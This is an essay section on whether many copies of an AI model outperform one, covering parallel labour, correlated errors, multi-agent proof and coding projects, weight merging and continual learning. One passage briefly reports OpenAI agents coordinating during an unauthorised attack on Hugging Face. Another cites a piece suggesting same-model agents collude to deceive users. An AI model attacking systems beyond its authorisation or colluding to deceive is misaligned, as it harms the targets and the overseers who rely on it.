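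The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much, so output is proportional to I. The second is that developers can trade computing power used for training against computing power used for running the model, at a steady rate of exchange, for instance by distilling a large model into a small one or by training a small model for longer than usual. If an owner doubles the number of chips and uses them for both training and running, output rises by a factor of 2 × 2ᶜ. With c equal to 1, output quadruples, because it doubles once from having more copies and again from having better ones. Human workers have no equivalent, because doubling the number of doctors does not make any of them better trained.

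This tradeoff matters for Ord's expensive first systems. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and its owner would spend $100 billion running copies of it. With c equal to 1, spending $10 billion on training would cut the running bill to $10 billion, and the total from $101 billion to $20 billion. Any more training would cost more than it saved. If the owner would spend only $1 billion running copies, extra training would not save money. High running costs therefore give a developer with many customers a strong reason to spend more on training a model that is cheaper to run, and the best split between training and running is roughly even. *Counting AGIs* reports that Epoch found the same balance, and that OpenAI's spending appeared to match it.

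Erdil and Besiroglu expected the trade to work over only a few factors of ten, and at some point further training would stop improving a model at a given job. They also left out the fall in prices that would follow if copies flooded a market. Their assumption that twice as many copies produce twice as much holds only for work that can be divided freely among them.

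## Whether many copies get more done than one

Doubling the number of copies doubles the output only if every copy has useful work to do that no other copy is doing. This is easy to arrange when copies can search separate files for mistakes or translate separate pages. Extra copies help much less with work like debugging, where each step depends on the one before.

Most projects mix steps that can be done at the same time with steps that must be done in order. By Amdahl's law, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order sets a minimum time for the whole job. Suppose a project contains 2,000 hours of work and its longest chain takes 200 of them. If the copies lose no time to communication, ten of them need at most 380 hours, which is 200 for the chain plus a tenth of the other 1,800. A hundred copies need at most 218 hours, and a million still need 200. A single copy running ten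 times as fast would also finish in 200 hours, and one running a hundred times as fast would take 20.

### More time or more people

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) described time as an economic resource that allows events to happen one after another, and called it "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity, and a long series of such discoveries separates the present from the eleventh century. Intel could, with difficulty, have hired twice as many researchers to try to release new chips twice as fast, but it did not. Yudkowsky inferred that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that had to build on its current ones.

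He thought that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admitted that this was only an impression and that he did not know most of the fields involved.

If he was right about the pattern, how much copies would help depends on its cause. Scientific problems may have become harder as fast as the workforce grew, or most scientific work may consist of steps that must be done in order. In either case, copies would do little better than the same number of human scientists. But the cause may instead be human habits. Some fields may have to wait for stubborn older scientists to retire, and a large organisation may have room for only a few people whose ideas count. Yudkowsky found these explanations more plausible, and they need not apply to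 AI.

Yudkowsky's main example of people thinking together was a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a World Team. More than 50,000 people contributed to the team, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Unlike the human players, AIs might be able to copy chess skill from one to another. An AI that had analysed a position might also be able to pass its state of mind to a hundred copies, each of which could explore a different continuation. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence about the limits of large groups.

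### Slow corporations

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who both study how AI might speed up its own development, proposed a way to think about extra research labour in 2025. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary AI companies:

| Company | Time available | Researchers and engineers | Chips (Nvidia H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
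| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 20,000 | 200,000 |

All three can do about the same total computation, ten million chip-years. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50 years of work.

Some people argue that automating research would speed up AI progress very little because computation is the real limit. If so, SlowCorp should achieve nearly as much in a week as NormalCorp does in a year. Most people would find that hard to believe, since SlowCorp's staff would barely have time to plan their first experiments and look at the results. If having less time and fewer staff would slow SlowCorp down so much, having more of both should speed AutomatedCorp up. Anyone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second needs to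 explain why extra labour stops being useful at roughly the amount companies have today.

One possible reason AutomatedCorp would gain less than SlowCorp would lose is that today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. The methods would fit both companies badly, which would add to the harm from SlowCorp's labour shortage and reduce AutomatedCorp's gain, although AutomatedCorp's researchers would have decades to find better ones. Jonathan Mann, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, objected that discovery often depends on conceptual breakthroughs that are hard to divide among many people. This objection applies more to AutomatedCorp's larger staff than to its extra time.

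AutomatedCorp has both more researchers and more time than NormalCorp, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each contributes. Its researchers are also as good as the hundred best in the world, so some of its advantage comes from ability. AutomatedCorp gets a million person-years of work, 250 times as many as NormalCorp. A company could get as much work by employing a million people for one year, but few people would expect it to make the same progress.

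### The stepping-on-toes effect

Economists call the loss from many researchers working at once the stepping-on-toes effect. They measure it with an exponent, λ (lambda):

rate of progress = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41 percent, and a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.8, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 40 times as fast.

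Speeding researchers up avoids this loss. If they and everything they depended on ran a hundred times as fast, they would do a century of research in a year, whatever the value of λ. Suppose λ is 0.5, ignoring differences in ability and any limit set by experiments. AutomatedCorp's 50 years with five times the staff would produce about 112 times NormalCorp's progress (50 × √5). A million people working for one year would produce about 16 times NormalCorp's progress (√250).

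The case for copying therefore depends heavily on the value of λ. If λ is 0.5, speeding up research a hundredfold through numbers alone would take ten thousand times as many researchers. The world has about nine million, so this would mean 90 billion human-speed workers, far more than any of the estimates of how many copies could run.

λ is difficult to measure from the history of science. If progress stays steady while the number of researchers grows, λ may be low, or the remaining problems may have become harder. For people, λ also combines several kinds of loss. For example, two laboratories may race to make the same discovery, and a field that expands quickly may have to hire less able researchers. Copies of one excellent researcher would all be equally able, but they might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they would tend to have the same ideas.

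### Copies that make the same mistakes

A group can be more reliable than its members if their mistakes are independent. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

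Even different AI models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had built them.

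Models also give similar answers when there is no single right one. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for 50 metaphors about time each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. A thousand people would probably have produced more variety. Similar answers matter little for translating a manual but a great deal for research, where the useful idea may be one that few people would think of.

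Copies of one model presumably resemble each other more than different models do. Anthropic examined this in experiments published in August 2026, which 冷眸 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*. Agents built on the same model behaved much alike and often made the same important decisions. When each chose what looked best for itself, they ended up making the same choice. They also struggled to combine information scattered among them. The best groups reached the right conclusion only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information.

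Voting can still correct random slips. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the technology company Cognizant used it on a puzzle that needs more than a million correct moves in a row. A model that made one mistake in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing. Cognizant gave each move to several copies and accepted the first answer to lead the others by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error. The extra copies made the chain of moves reliable, but they could not shorten it. Voting would not have helped with a move that most copies misunderstood in the same way.

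### Making copies differ, and making them cooperate

The owner of a thousand copies can make them less alike by telling each one to start from a different assumption, read different material or attack the others' conclusions. The developer could also train some copies separately, but would then have to store and run several sets of weights.

Copies may become useful critics of one another just by working on different parts of a problem. During Anthropic's first successful attempt to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one agent planned an argument that relied on a false claim about certain fractions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that another agent noticed the mistake, and the first then dropped its plan. In another case, an agent estimated that a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one, would take days. A second agent saw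 that the lemma's proof depended on a result that the team expected to take months. All the agents used the same general-purpose model, so copies do not always make the same errors.

Copies may also find it easier than people to work towards the same goal. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called a group of AI copies or near-copies a "copy clan". Like Sotala, they expected shared goals to prevent many of the conflicts that arise in human organisations. Unlike a person, a copy clan that received a hundred times the pay could spend it on a hundred times as many working hours, provided that its work could be divided.

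Copies with identical weights can still have different aims, because they may be serving different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four simulated settings where several users had to share something, such as a budget, a body of code or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. When the agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating priorities improved the results.

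Agents with a common goal can also waste time organising themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that researchers gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the computer game Minecraft. The colony never flourished. Four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of using one piece of fertiliser on one block of wheat.

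Teams may make poor use of their best members too. A study by Emory and Stanford universities, covered in Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), found that teams of agents did worse than their most capable member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Identical copies could have the same problem despite being equally capable, because a copy that had read a crucial document would know more than copies that had not.

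Some of these failures may be temporary. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Noam Brown, who leads much of this research, said multi-agent behaviour had been very difficult to train. In an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided the work without anyone telling them to. A co-ordinated group can also pursue a bad plan more effectively than a single agent can.

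### When more agents help

A fair comparison between one agent and a team has to give both the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools and a fixed allowance of tokens. The tests covered 180 combinations of model, team and task, with models from three companies.

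The results depended heavily on the type of task. Teams with a central co-ordinator scored about 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could have spent on the problem. Adding agents also tended to help less, or to do harm, once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks.

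When computation is not capped, a team of agents can do better than one just by using more of it. Anthropic's first multi-agent research system, from 2025, beat a single agent by more than 90 percent on the company's own tests. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to the extra computation. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The gain is still useful to an owner with spare chips and a deadline, but it does not show that ten agents do ten times the work of one.

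Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects, reviewed each other's findings and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21. The team used about 27 million tokens and the separate agents 6.5 million, so the team found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times the tokens.

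Most of that advantage came from searching in more places. About half of the flaws the team found lay outside the directories that the separate agents had to search. Within the same directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens for each flaw. Co-ordination helped by letting agents decide where to look and develop specialities, and Anthropic expects this to matter more as models improve.

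In the same set of experiments, several teams had twelve hours to build a browser-based text role-playing game, a job with many connected parts. *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* (Bai, 2026) reports that the versions they delivered were unusable. Agents in such projects sometimes avoid conflict by working in complete isolation, which leaves nobody to make the pieces fit together.

Teams of agents can sometimes work well on software, though. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, in February 2026. At first, each agent could pick a different failed test and fix its cause. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, which the compiler had to process as one enormous job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others'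 work, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher in charge, solved this by having an existing compiler process most of Linux's files and the new one only a random selection. Different agents then hit different bugs and could work in parallel again.

Newer models have taken on larger projects. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The system starts up and runs. Whether people can divide a job therefore depends partly on how they organize it, and better models seem able to do more of the organizing themselves.

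### Why formal proof divides so well

Large teams have had their clearest successes in formal proof, which means writing a mathematical argument in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Ordinary proofs leave out whatever an expert would find obvious, so a formal version is much longer.

Agents can write the parts of a formal proof in almost any order, even though its results depend on each other. Once a team has stated a lemma exactly, one agent can use it in a larger proof while another is still proving it. Neither needs to know how the other is working, because the rest of the proof relies only on the lemma's statement. The computer then accepts or rejects each part, so the team does not have to trust its author or debate its quality.

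The main danger is a false statement, since any work built on it may be wasted. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several errors early. The agents also had a great advantage over researchers who face an open question, because they already knew the main steps of the proof. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and later mathematicians had simplified his argument.

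Even so, the first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a system called Prove2Me, which kept a graph of every statement and the statements it depended on. Agents could see from the graph which parts were ready to prove. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that developed the system, adds that agents without it had also duplicated each other's work.

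With this system, dozens of agents finished in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. People occasionally advised them on priorities. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would take a single copy about three years at 62 tokens a second, the speed of the comparable Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents and an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, as Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to guide them. They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, and one of them acted as leader. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents,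 because the model was newer and Anthropic supplied 47 lemmas from the first project.

A rough estimate of that effect is still possible. At 62 tokens a second, one copy would take about a year to write two billion tokens. If it needed the same number of tokens as the team, 1,000 agents were about 310 times as fast as one. That is well short of a 1,000-fold gain, but much more than the 32-fold gain a λ of 0.5 would imply.

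The Langlands–Tunnell theorem determined when the team finished. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (iXBT, 2026) reports that the leader first set aside 47 hard statements and assigned almost everyone to ten easier ones, which took about 70 minutes. Late in the run, nearly everything was complete except Langlands–Tunnell, which one agent had given less than a 1 percent chance of completion. The leader sent about 750 agents to work on it. They broke it into 2,418 smaller problems, in up to ten layers, and completed it 28.4 hours into the run. The final check of the whole proof followed 18 minutes later.

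Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used a team of agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory. The agents turned it into about 16 million lines of computer-checked code. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company was at first unsure the project would work, because the agents had to keep every connection between the theorems intact. Axiom gave the agents only a loose hierarchy, and they worked out for themselves which tasks they could do in parallel.

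All of these projects translated mathematics that people had already worked out. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, praised the result but said we learned nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A researcher with an open question may not know which lemmas to state, and having an agent prove the wrong ones would not help answer it.

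Large teams of agents have also begun to work on open questions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematical problem within a few days. Even an open problem in mathematics has an exact goal and a reliable way to check the answer. In most other sciences, agents would also have to agree on what counts as a good result, and a thousand copies with the same poor judgement could quickly agree on a bad standard.

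## Whether one AI's learning can be passed to the rest

The 1,000 agents in Anthropic's second Fermat project shared their lemmas through a database, but running them did not change the model's weights. Anything they discovered about how to organise a large proof will help later copies only if someone wrote it down or Anthropic trains a new model on records of the work.

An owner can copy a finished model with everything it knows, but copies that keep learning in different jobs may or may not be able to pool what they learn. If they can, a million copies could gather a million years of experience in a year, and each could draw on all of it. Otherwise, each copy has to learn its job alone.

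### Mortal brains and immortal programs

Geoffrey Hinton makes the best-known argument that machines can pool their learning. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he calls a computation mortal if its knowledge works only on the hardware that acquired it. A brain's computation is mortal because each brain learns to use the quirks of its own cells and wiring. Engineers could build low-power analog chips that learn the same way, but what a chip had learned would be lost when it broke.

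Digital chips use far more energy, and manufacturers have to make them very precisely so that they all compute the same thing, but many machines can then run exactly the same network. Hinton calls digital systems immortal because, if the weights have been saved, new machines can run the network after the old ones are destroyed.

A younger brain or analog chip can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he estimated that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. Copies of a digital network can instead exchange proposed changes to their weights. With a trillion weights, they would share "of the order of a trillion bits", according to a podcast quotation in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. That is about ten billion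 times as much as a sentence carries.

Hinton said in the June interview that digital systems are billions of times better than people at sharing information. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, which summarizes a lecture he gave that month, puts the figure at millions. He considers this advantage one reason why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, and he thinks digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people.

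### Averaging, step by step

In an October 2025 interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton described a thousand copies of a network that each read a different part of the internet. Each copy works out how it would like to change its weights, and then all of them make the average of the changes. Two copies with two weights each are enough to show how this works. Suppose one copy reads a page about chemistry and the other a page about law:

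| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Change wanted after the chemistry page | +0.2 | 0 |
| Change wanted after the law page | 0 | −0.4 |
| Average change | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Both copies afterwards | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Averaging the changes makes the two copies identical again, and each can then read another page. Averaging halves each change, but if the changes are small, the result is what a single copy would have calculated from both pages together. Two copies therefore learn the same as one, in about half the time.

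Developers already train large models this way, with many groups of chips working on different text and combining their results every few seconds. Hinton's argument therefore explains how a model can learn so much before its release, but it doesn't show that copies could work separately for six months and then average their weights.

Averaging the weights of separately trained copies can produce errors. Suppose a different two-weight network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second, and both weights start at 1. Two copies separately learn to multiply the input by 4, one by raising its first weight to 4 and the other by raising its second. The average of each weight is 2.5, so the combined network multiplies its input by 6.25 instead of 4. Frequent averaging keeps the errors small. If the copies had stopped to average when each had learned to multiply by only 1.1, the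 combined network would have multiplied by 1.1025, which is close to the 1.1 that each copy had learned.

Averaging the copies' weights frequently also requires fast connections. If sending a trillion weights takes 13 minutes, copies in separate offices could exchange all their weights a few times an hour at most. Compression would help, but their weights would still diverge more between exchanges than those of copies in one training run.

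The number of bits exchanged is also a poor measure of how much the copies learn. A page of 500 words contains about 3,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 bits at one bit per character. A copy that reads it may adjust all of its trillion weights, but an identical copy could work out the same adjustments from the page itself, so the adjustments contain at most about 3,000 bits of new information. Sending them saves the other copy the work of reading, which is a lot of work if the first copy has read a whole library or practised a skill for a month.

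### Merging models that trained apart

Researchers have tried to combine models that learned separately. They usually start with one base model and fine-tune several copies of it, which means training each further on a narrower task. *Task arithmetic*, a simple method of merging them, adds up the changes:

merged weights = base weights + k × (sum of the specialists' changes)

If k is one divided by the number of specialists, this is a plain average of their weights. Merging normally requires a shared base, because networks that start from different random weights can store the same skill in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers.

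Even with a shared base, specialists often change the same weight in different directions, and averaging cancels part of each change. Researchers call this interference. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that a merge disturbs the base model in proportion to k and to the square root of the interference. At a fixed learning rate, the estimated disturbance also grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. Four times as much separate training would therefore about double it, making copies that spend months in different jobs harder to merge.

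Merging can still work. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that task arithmetic produced models better than both the base model and any single specialist once it combined a moderate number of specialists. Two methods more sophisticated than task arithmetic performed about as well as the base model. But fewer than half of the specialists beat the base model on their own, so the merged model had a low standard to beat.

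Stronger evidence comes from *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), which merged specialist models for following instructions, programming, mathematics, safety and languages after extra training to reduce interference between them. Measured against the specialist in each field, the best merged models averaged 102.9 percent of the specialists' scores in one model family and 104.6 percent in another. One network could therefore hold all five skills without an average loss, although an average can hide a decline in one field.

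These models had only 8 or 9 billion weights, and combining five specialists is much easier than combining a million copies. If only one copy in a thousand learns something, a plain average keeps a thousandth of the change, so a weight that should rise by 0.2 rises by 0.0002. The owner could raise k to preserve the lesson, but that would also increase the disturbance from all the other changes.

Merging can also damage a model in ways that test scores don't show. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model may give as many correct answers as before but become worse at judging how likely each answer is to be correct. This would be a problem for a company that relied on copies to flag their own uncertain answers.

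### Teaching through outputs

Distillation avoids most of these problems, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and the two can differ in design, size and starting weights. It resembles Hinton's account of how one brain teaches another, but a digital teacher can provide more information than a human one. At each step in a text, it can give the student its probability for every possible next word. If the teacher gives 97 percent to "Canberra" and 2 percent to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the student learns that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer as well as that Canberra is the right one.

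*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, with 8 billion weights, learned from a stronger one. The tasks were chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Without training, the small model could not complete any chain of more than one step. After training on records of a stronger agent's successes, it completed 60 percent of the one-step tasks, 40 percent of the three-step chains, 20 percent of the five-step chains and 6.7 percent of the ten-step chains. On the one-step tasks, it did better than a model four times its size. The training passed a useful skill from one model to another, but the small model was still unreliable on longer chains.

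Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so a company cannot easily keep the model's skills to itself once customers can use it. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 newsletter, *AI #193*, names OpenAI's Astra as the new favourite target of "massive fraudulent distillation", in which outsiders train their own models on its answers.

A developer could pool the experience of a million copies by collecting records of their work, selecting the successful attempts and training the next model on them. Customers would have to agree, and the lessons would reach other copies only when the new model came out. But in 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 within three months, whereas each new doctor needs about a decade of training. Every new copy would begin with lessons from millions of earlier jobs, so even this slow form of sharing would spread experience much faster than any human profession has.

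### Notes that every copy can read

One AI agent can pass on what it has learned without any change to the weights. It writes notes in a file, and other agents read them before they start. Those agents can even run on a different model from the one that wrote the notes.

Notes written by one AI model can greatly improve another's performance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent built on the model Mistral Large on 97 tasks. The agent succeeded on 6.4 percent of attempts without notes, 10.3 percent with notes from its own experience, and 17 percent with notes based on instruction. With notes built by Anthropic's Sonnet model, it succeeded on 28.9 percent.

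The agent still failed most of the time, and its own notes did not make it more dependable. It solved 3.1 percent of the tasks on all four of its attempts, whether it had no notes, notes from experience or notes from instruction. Sonnet's notes raised that figure to 9.3 percent. The agent also lost some of its earlier successes, retaining 88 percent of the solutions it had found through experience but only 65 percent of those it had found through instruction.

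Some skills are hard to put into notes. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next. Patel doubts that anyone would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He had a similar problem with a coding agent that kept a summary of its work. The agent sometimes undid an improvement that had taken a lot of effort, because the summary left out the reason for it.

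Sharing is also limited by how much text a model can read at once. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) reports that some models could take in one to two million tokens, the upper end being about 25 novels. If a million copies each wrote one 500-word page a day, they would produce about 670 million tokens a day, over 300 times as much as such a model could read at once. Something would have to select the pages that matter for a given job. A search program can do that well when the useful page shares words or ideas with the problem, but it may miss a lesson from a field that looks unrelated.

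### Sharing internal states

In his account of automated firms, Dwarkesh Patel expected copies of an AI to avoid practically all misunderstanding by exchanging their internal states directly. These states are the numbers a model computes while it works. A word conveys only a small part of them, so sending the numbers seems to communicate much more than conversation does.

Exact copies of today's language models can save time by sharing their numerical records of a text, but this adds no knowledge. One copy can read a long document and send its record to a hundred others, which can then continue from the same point. Mistral Large 2's record of a 100,000-token text takes up 36 gigabytes, roughly 80,000 times the size of the text, but a link of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in about half a minute. Any of the other copies could have computed the same record by reading the text. If the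 first copy had also written out some reasoning, sending those words would have been enough too. Models could share something that text leaves out only if they reasoned partly without words.

Copies whose weights have diverged can't simply use each other's records, because the same numbers may represent different things in each. Compressed states have also not yet proved a good way to teach. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Cartridges, a method that packs material into a small trained component that developers can attach to an unchanged model. On recent changes to Wikipedia, the model scored 0.8 points lower on average with the component than without it.

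Patel himself saw a possible advantage in communicating through words. Fitting a thought into a short message forces the sender to compress it, which may turn a mass of information into an insight. Perfect copies of every thought could leave the receiver with a lot of irrelevant detail.

A capable model might instead write new knowledge straight into another model's weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra had worked out from another network's weights that the network played the video game Pong. Astra also fixed a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thought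 Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments by people. The work shows that direct editing is possible in simple cases. Transferring a year's experience as a lawyer would require a person or a model to find out where a large network stores that experience.

### Why new learning damages old

A problem similar to interference affects even a single model. Many skills in a neural network depend on the same weights, so training on a new task can make the network worse at an old one. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as a substantial loss of earlier abilities caused by later learning. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. According to *CLaaS* (2026), earlier research found that it gets worse as language models grow.

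People forget too, but usually more gradually. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting much else, while the cortex changes slowly. Language models don't have separate systems for fast and slow learning.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies for interference between old and new learning into three families. Replay mixes old material with the new. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills. The third family adds new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. Its most popular method, low-rank adaptation, attaches a small set of extra weights to a frozen model. A company could keep a separate set for each customer, but the customers' copies would then not share what they learned, and combining the sets would bring back interference.

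*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved its finance results by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Rewriting instructions can therefore also cause forgetting, because new text replaces old. Only a form of self-distillation, in which the model imitates its earlier self while it learns, ended with all three scores at or above where they started.

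The results changed when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia over several months. With self-distillation, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts but also lost some old ones. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO did better, raising the score on new facts by as much as 6.2 points at one stage without a matching loss on the old ones.

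GRPO did badly, however, when the model had to predict from company reports whether share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Such price movements depend heavily on luck, so GRPO could reward a bad prediction that happened to come true. Self-distillation worked better, raising accuracy on future years to about 62 percent. No method did well on every kind of change. Larger models might give different results, but an AI at work would meet all these kinds of change at once, often without knowing which one it faced.

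### One model learning every job

Continual learning is a deployed model's ability to keep gaining lasting skills from its work. Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of it was a "huge huge problem". People are valuable employees, he wrote, mainly because they build up knowledge of the job, examine their failures and make many small improvements. A model may start out better than the average person but not improve. He expected that if AI progress stopped then, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of office jobs.

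He also expected an enormous gain once researchers solved the problem. Copies of the AI would work throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if its algorithms didn't improve any further. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any office job as easily as a person.

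Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also saw the missing ability as a major obstacle. Others thought Patel exaggerated it. Transformer reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special breakthrough. Mowshowitz thought models could transform the world even without the ability.

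Lambert's view has become more plausible as models have learned to use longer texts. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel considers whether a model could keep its first six months at work in its context, the text it can consult at one time. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. A person who spent all of them listening to speech at 160 words a minute, the speed of a spoken presentation, would hear almost ten million words, or about 13 million tokens. That is six or seven times what the longest contexts held in early 2026. A few more years of progress could plausibly make contexts long enough for one worker's six months.

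Patel thinks the lessons from a million workers would have to go back into the weights, because a context that grows with every user would become too large, while training compresses experience and can reveal general patterns in it. He estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computation to run models, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve them. Yet a model can learn what customers need and which mistakes it tends to make only by doing this work.

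Pooling would be especially useful for jobs that a developer can't simulate, but it would also be harder there. A thousand copies can each practise on a fresh version of the same software and see which approach works, whereas nobody can rerun a court case or an election. If the copies handled a thousand real cases, the facts would differ in each, so it would be hard to tell which decision had won a case. Patel notes that models in training need perhaps a million times as many examples as people to learn something. At that ratio, a model would learn only about as much from the experience of a million copies as one person learns alone. Continual learning would need to become far more efficient before one model could master every job as Patel described.

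He has also become less confident that the first company to make progress would dominate the market. In his December 2025 essay, he expected the first versions to be imperfect and rivals to copy and improve them quickly. A reader replying on Dwarkesh Podcast agreed that the millionth consultant would learn little new, but expected AI research to have so many rare problems that even the billionth copy would discover something important. If so, pooled learning would remain valuable in the work most likely to speed up AI progress, although averaging would tend to dilute those rare discoveries.

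By late 2026, researchers had several partial solutions. Google's Titans design runs a small memory network beside a frozen model and updates it when something unexpected happens. Its later Nested Learning method lets parts of a network change at different speeds, and a prototype did better than a standard design on several language tests. IBM's Gabe Goodhart said this had not solved forgetting. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas he and his colleagues have developed. He has co-founded a laboratory to build agents that never stop learning.

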